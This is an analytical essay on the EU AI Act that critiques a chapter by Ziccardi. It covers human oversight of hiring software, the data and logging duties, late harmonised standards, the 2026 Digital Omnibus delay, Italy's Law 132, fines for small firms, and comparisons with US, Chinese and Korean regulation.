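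Sampling works better as a first step. If the four misplaced applicants all had career breaks, the recruiter could pull out the other applications with one and review those too. If there were 120, this would take another 12 hours and cost €360. The employer would have spent €660 instead of €3,000 and could correct most of the errors, as long as the recruiter noticed the pattern.

The law allows this approach, because the oversight duty increases with the risk and the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* does not require a person to review every output. The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though there may be exceptions for police and border authorities.

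The example weakens the reason Ziccardi gives for his rating. He writes that companies need procedures for intervening in real time, which is difficult when a system is highly automated. Real-time intervention may be difficult with software that controls a power grid, but a recruiter has days to correct a list and can override a score with one click. It is harder for the recruiter to know which scores to override. Article 14 also requires that the people in charge be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter who spends only a minute on each application can finish all 1,000 in under 17 hours and may approve nearly every mistake.

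Ziccardi's conclusion is more convincing than his reason for it. A provider writes most of the documentation once and then updates it, but the employer needs alert and competent people for every vacancy. He suggests intuitive monitoring interfaces and regular review protocols as remedies. These would help the recruiter in the example only if she also has the time to use them and the authority to disagree with the software's output. Whether oversight is harder than robustness depends on the system, and his chapter gives no measure for ranking them.

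### Missing duties: data, logs and the deployer's share

The Act sets seven requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. Ziccardi's list of five leaves out data governance (Article 10) and automatic record-keeping (Article 12). He discusses biased data in his section on ethics, but he mentions training data in his account of the compliance duties only as something to describe in the technical documentation.

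Article 10 requires much more than a description of the data. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must check for bias, know where the data came from, deal with any gaps, and take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate. If the hiring software learned from ten years of decisions at a company that hired mostly men, the provider could document this fully and still breach Article 10. A provider that used Ziccardi's five duties as a checklist could make this mistake.

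Checking for bias can require the data that privacy law protects most strictly, such as data on ethnic origin or health. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, if the use is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply. The stated reason is that deployers can cause bias too.

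Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a rejected applicant complains four months later, the employer needs those logs to check what the software did.

Article 26 contains most of the employer's other duties, which Ziccardi's list does not separate from the provider's. The employer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It does not have to write the technical documentation unless it becomes a provider itself, for example by putting its own name on the software or substantially modifying it. Under Article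 27, a public university using the same software would usually also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, but most private employers would not.

### Ziccardi's compliance advice and the late standards

For high-risk systems, Ziccardi recommends combining internal and external audits with automatic monitoring and regular checks by independent bodies. He adds that international standards can give a company a competitive advantage and make it easier to show compliance. Above all, he wants developers to build in risk management, transparency and human oversight from the earliest stages.

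The last piece of advice is the soundest. In the hiring example, a provider can add a missing page to the instructions in an afternoon, but a model trained on unsuitable data may need retraining. AgID explains that the law requires assessment by an outside body only for certain biometric systems and for products whose sector rules require one, so the external audit is often optional. It could still find faults that the provider's staff had missed.

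International standards are less useful for proving legal compliance than Ziccardi implies. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists published international standards on AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) and explainability (ISO/IEC TS 6254). These can help a company organise its work, but only harmonised European standards create a legal presumption that a system complies. Publishing a standard is not enough to create that presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act and then decides whether to submit its reference to the Official Journal.

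The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a Council of the EU document gives August 2026 as the second. By then they had finished one standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, so it addresses none of Ziccardi's five duties directly. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the other standards were still in development.

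Several drafts have at least reached consultation:

- **Risk management:** CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May.
- **Logging:** CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* has been at the same stage since 28 May, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027.
- **Human oversight:** The German standards institute took comments until 7 October on DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft that costs at least €105.20 to buy.

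If the logging forecast holds, providers will have about six months to apply that standard before the duties for Annex III systems begin. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft when its consultation succeeds. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation will go into the next version, so companies may at first have to work with a text with known faults. The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make it more open.

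According to the 2026 amending law, late standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some of the difficulty Ziccardi rates therefore comes from missing technical guidance rather than from the duties themselves. Until the standards are ready, companies can use official guides, such as the one on human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

### Chatbots, generated content and manipulation

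Ziccardi names two duties for limited-risk systems. The first is the chatbot notice, which he considers easy. The second is to prevent deceptive manipulation, including through subliminal techniques. He says developers can do this without much technical difficulty by designing ethical interfaces and avoiding "dark patterns", which trick people into choices they would not otherwise make.

The second duty does not appear in Article 50. Article 5 bans harmful manipulation, whatever the system's risk level. Ziccardi lists it among the bans earlier in the chapter, but a developer who reads only the part on compliance could mistake a prohibited practice for a design problem. Article 5 does not ban dark patterns that are unlikely to cause significant harm, though the same developer might think the AI Act forbids them all. These milder ones may still break consumer law or the EU's rules for online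 platforms.

Ziccardi's compliance list also omits the rules on generated content. According to the European Commission, Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, with exceptions such as source code. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written texts on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed or taken editorial responsibility for. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers whose generators were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

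An employer that answers applicants' questions through a chatbot can rely on Ziccardi's advice and display a clear message. If it publishes an AI-generated video in which its real director appears to welcome applicants, it must also disclose that the video is artificial, and the provider of the video tool must make sure the file carries a machine-readable mark.

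## Enforcement, delay and competition with the United States and China (2025 to 2026)

Ziccardi closes his chapter in the volume edited by Basile and colleagues with doubts about whether the AI Act will work in practice. He wrote in early 2025, before any authority could impose a fine, so most of these doubts are forecasts. He expects the Act's limits to become clear over the next five years, which is how long he says it will take to put the whole Act into effect. The original timetable was shorter for most of the Act, ending in August 2027, but public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

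### What Ziccardi doubts and what he reports

Ziccardi thinks the EU may struggle to enforce the Act, because it depends on national authorities whose funding and technical skills vary between member states. He also expects the paperwork to burden companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, which have fewer people to write documentation and prepare for periodic checks.

Ziccardi attributes other doubts to critics. Politicians and the technology industry fear that the Act will slow innovation and leave European companies behind American and Chinese rivals. Some warn that Europe could end up with standards that no other technological power adopts. Critics also say that new models will make the rules outdated, and Ziccardi comes close to agreeing, since he himself offers ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek as examples. He adds as his own view that many politicians have become impatient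 with regulation and with independent supervisory authorities.

Ziccardi still concludes that the Act is a fundamental step towards responsible regulation, and says the task is to keep it from holding back innovation. He says Europe could become the world's reference point for ethical AI or fall behind countries with more flexible rules, but does not say which he expects.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

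Ziccardi mentions the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, but not the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, widened the Office's role. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National market-surveillance authorities supervise most other systems.

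If OpenAI failed to tell people that ChatGPT is a machine, the AI Office would handle the case. The Italian authority would supervise an Italian start-up that built hiring software on an OpenAI model. It would also supervise an employer who used ChatGPT itself to rank applicants, because the Office supervises deployers only when they belong to the provider's group. National authorities also remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

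The Office can enter and seal business premises, copy records, demand access to a system and make a company's promises binding. It can also charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €2 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €274,000 a day. A national authority that suspects a breach within the Office's remit can ask it to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

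This division partly addresses Ziccardi's doubt about unequal authorities, because a small member state no longer has to investigate the largest AI companies alone. But the Office also needs money and experts, and the 2026 law provides for adequate resources only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so they depend on the EU budget.

### Italy's Law 132

Italy published its own AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), in the Gazzetta Ufficiale on 25 September 2025, and the law took effect on 10 October. *Le norme italiane sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), an alert from the law firm Bird & Bird, describes Italy as the first member state with a comprehensive law to accompany the AI Act.

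Law 132 gives the main roles to two government agencies. AgID accredits and monitors the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market, including inspections and penalties. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for financial markets and insurance supervise AI in their own sectors. Public bodies must do almost all of this work with the staff and money they already have, which is close to the shortage Ziccardi feared.

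The choice also bears on his remark about independent regulators. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the prime minister appoints the head of ACN, and AgID also answers to the government. Parliament elects the members of the data protection authority, which asked for the role but did not get it. The authority keeps its powers over personal data, and the 2026 police decree strengthened its part in facial recognition. Even so, a government agency will normally decide whether to investigate a ministry that uses a high-risk system, which is a weakness however technically skilled the agency is.

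Burelli (2026), in *Commento all'art. 1*, warns that because Italy's Law 132 repeats the AI Act's aims in slightly different words, people may think that a protection comes from Italian law when it comes from the EU. This matters because a person can rely on an EU regulation against a conflicting Italian rule. In 1973, the Court of Justice criticised Italy for causing this kind of confusion. Article 1 of Law 132 reduces the risk by requiring courts and officials to interpret the law in line with the AI Act.

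Burelli also questions why Italy legislated for areas such as health, work and justice before the EU's high-risk duties applied. Ziccardi had said the EU chose a regulation to avoid fragmented law. If other member states add their own sector rules, companies could still face some of that fragmentation.

### Fines and the burden on small firms

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

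For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is 7% of turnover, or €140 million, because that is more than €35 million. For a small firm with €10 million in turnover, the maximum is also 7%, or €700,000, but because it is the lower figure. Without the special rule for small firms, that firm could face a fine of €35 million, three and a half times its annual turnover.

Both firms therefore risk the same share of their turnover in fines. The Act would weigh more on small firms because of compliance costs. Suppose that testing and documenting one high-risk system costs €200,000, an invented figure. That would be 2% of the small firm's annual turnover and 0.01% of the large company's, and any other fixed cost would also take a larger share from the small firm. Ziccardi doesn't discuss the fines, but he is right that the burden comes from the paperwork.

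The 2026 law reduces some of the compliance burden. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may now use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest firms. Lawmakers also softened the AI literacy duty, partly because of its cost to smaller companies. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level. High-risk systems still need testing and documentation.

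Companies just above the limit for medium-sized firms get less protection. The 2026 law caps fines for these "small mid-caps" at the lower of the two figures for most breaches, but not for prohibited practices. A mid-cap with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to €35 million for a prohibited practice, which is 35% of its turnover. That share is five times the maximum for either firm in the example above. A company should check its products against Article 5 before it outgrows the small-firm category.

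### From the calls for a pause to the new dates

Pressure to delay the Act grew soon after Ziccardi wrote. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Mario Draghi, who had written the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, urged the Commission to delay the high-risk rules.

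The European Commission changed course on 19 November. Its *Proposta Digital Omnibus* (2025) would start the high-risk duties once the Commission had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with fixed dates as a fallback. The bans and the duties on general-purpose models already applied. Parliament and the Council kept the delay but set fixed dates, so companies would know when to be ready.

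The European Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans and the AI literacy duty |
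| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; fines for prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; Commission fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
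| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The official reasons for the delay, that national authorities and technical standards were late, support Ziccardi's first doubt. Ziccardi had expected delays mainly because companies would struggle to adapt, but governments and standards bodies fell behind first.

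Political pressure probably mattered as well. The Commission knew in July 2025 that the standards were late and still refused a pause, which suggests that the lateness alone did not change its mind. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Italian employers' federation Confindustria welcomed the simplification and asked for more legal certainty and duties in proportion to the risk. L'Indipendente's *L'AI Act ancora non c'è ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026) reported discontent among civil society groups and compared the delay to an eternity, given how fast AI develops.

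Others thought that the law changed little. The legal scholar Finocchiaro, writing in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, saw adjustments but nothing substantially new. Raposo called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. These descriptions fit the duties, most of which survive. Machinery is the main exception, because lawmakers moved it from the Act's direct high-risk rules to machinery law, which will have to contain equivalent requirements.

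The sixteen-month delay also increases the number of systems exempt from the high-risk duties. These duties do not cover systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless the provider significantly changes the design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling unchanged copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to reach the market before August 2026 to qualify for the exemption. Regular redesigns will bring some exempt systems under the rules, but the exemption also gives providers a reason to keep old designs. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

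The delay also leaves little enforcement to judge. Authorities have been able to fine companies for prohibited practices since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, and the main high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. The late start supports Ziccardi's doubt about creating the authorities, but it is not yet clear whether they will investigate well and treat similar cases alike.

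### Can the Act keep up with new models?

ChatGPT is a weak example of a model making the Act outdated, because lawmakers still had time to add the rules on general-purpose models after its release.

Providers of these models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model itself, so new uses do not make them obsolete.

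DeepSeek is a better example. Its V3 model is the basis of R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025. According to the company, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Act presumes a systemic risk only above 10^25, about three times as much. One of the most capable models of its time therefore fell below the threshold, and because DeepSeek released it openly, it could also qualify for an exemption from the documentation duties.

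The Commission can correct this without a new law, either by designating a particular model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, or by changing the threshold itself. Existing law can also fill gaps. On 30 January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's rise, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order the companies behind it to stop processing Italian users' data.

The Commission can also add or change high-risk uses in Annex III by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The limits on this power matter for the charge of obsolescence, because the Commission may add a use only in one of the eight areas already on the list, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing uses. It could add a new kind of hiring tool, but covering a danger in a ninth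 area would require amending the Act itself.

Lawmakers can make such a change fairly quickly. They used the 2026 law to ban AI systems that "undress" real people in images, and the ban began to apply about a year after the Commission proposed the law. Ziccardi therefore looks right to expect continual updates, but an Act that lawmakers can update is less rigid than the critics he reports suggest. Reopening the Act also carries a risk, since lawmakers used the same law to postpone the high-risk duties.

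### The United States, China and a Europe alone

Ziccardi describes the American model as mainly self-regulation, with the government intervening in selected areas such as national security and personal data. This was reasonable in early 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked a 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Contaldi, in *L'approccio regolatorio dell'Unione europea in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, also describes growing deregulation under Trump.

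By the summer of 2026, the US government was intervening directly in the release of leading models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement.

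These events weaken the contrast Ziccardi draws between a flexible America and a strict Europe. They do not entirely contradict him, because export controls are a national-security tool and he had named national security as an area where Washington intervenes. The AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the duties for systemic risk. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but the company can challenge the decision in the EU courts. The American framework is harder for companies to plan around, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

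A company that makes an ordinary product, such as hiring software, faces no US federal duties like those the EU imposes on high-risk systems, though some states have their own rules. The fear of a competitive disadvantage is therefore more plausible for such a company than for the developer of a leading model.

China also has more binding rules than a simple contrast with Europe suggests. Ziccardi mentions its strict rules on recommendation algorithms as well as facial recognition. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, including marks in the file's data, much as Article 50 does. In November 2026, its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These rules do not refute Ziccardi's view that Chinese regulation puts state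 control first, because similar tools can serve different purposes.

South Korea is stronger evidence against the idea that Europe will be alone. Its general AI law took effect in January 2026 and sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category close to the EU's high-risk one. These duties began almost two years before the EU's will begin, although the Korean government promised not to fine companies at first. But neither the United States nor China has adopted the EU's standards, so a European company selling worldwide still has to follow several sets of rules.

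In an interview with Feleppa (2026), *AI Act, Epifani*, Stefano Epifani, president of Italy's Foundation for Digital Sustainability, approved of the Act's protections on transparency and high-risk systems but saw the industrial gap with the United States and China as the real problem. He complained of too many rules and too little investment. Law 132 allows up to €1 billion of public investment in AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, which is small compared with the budgets of the largest American companies. Postponing the high-risk duties saves European companies some money and gives them more time, but it doesn't provide the computing power or capital they would need to train competing models.
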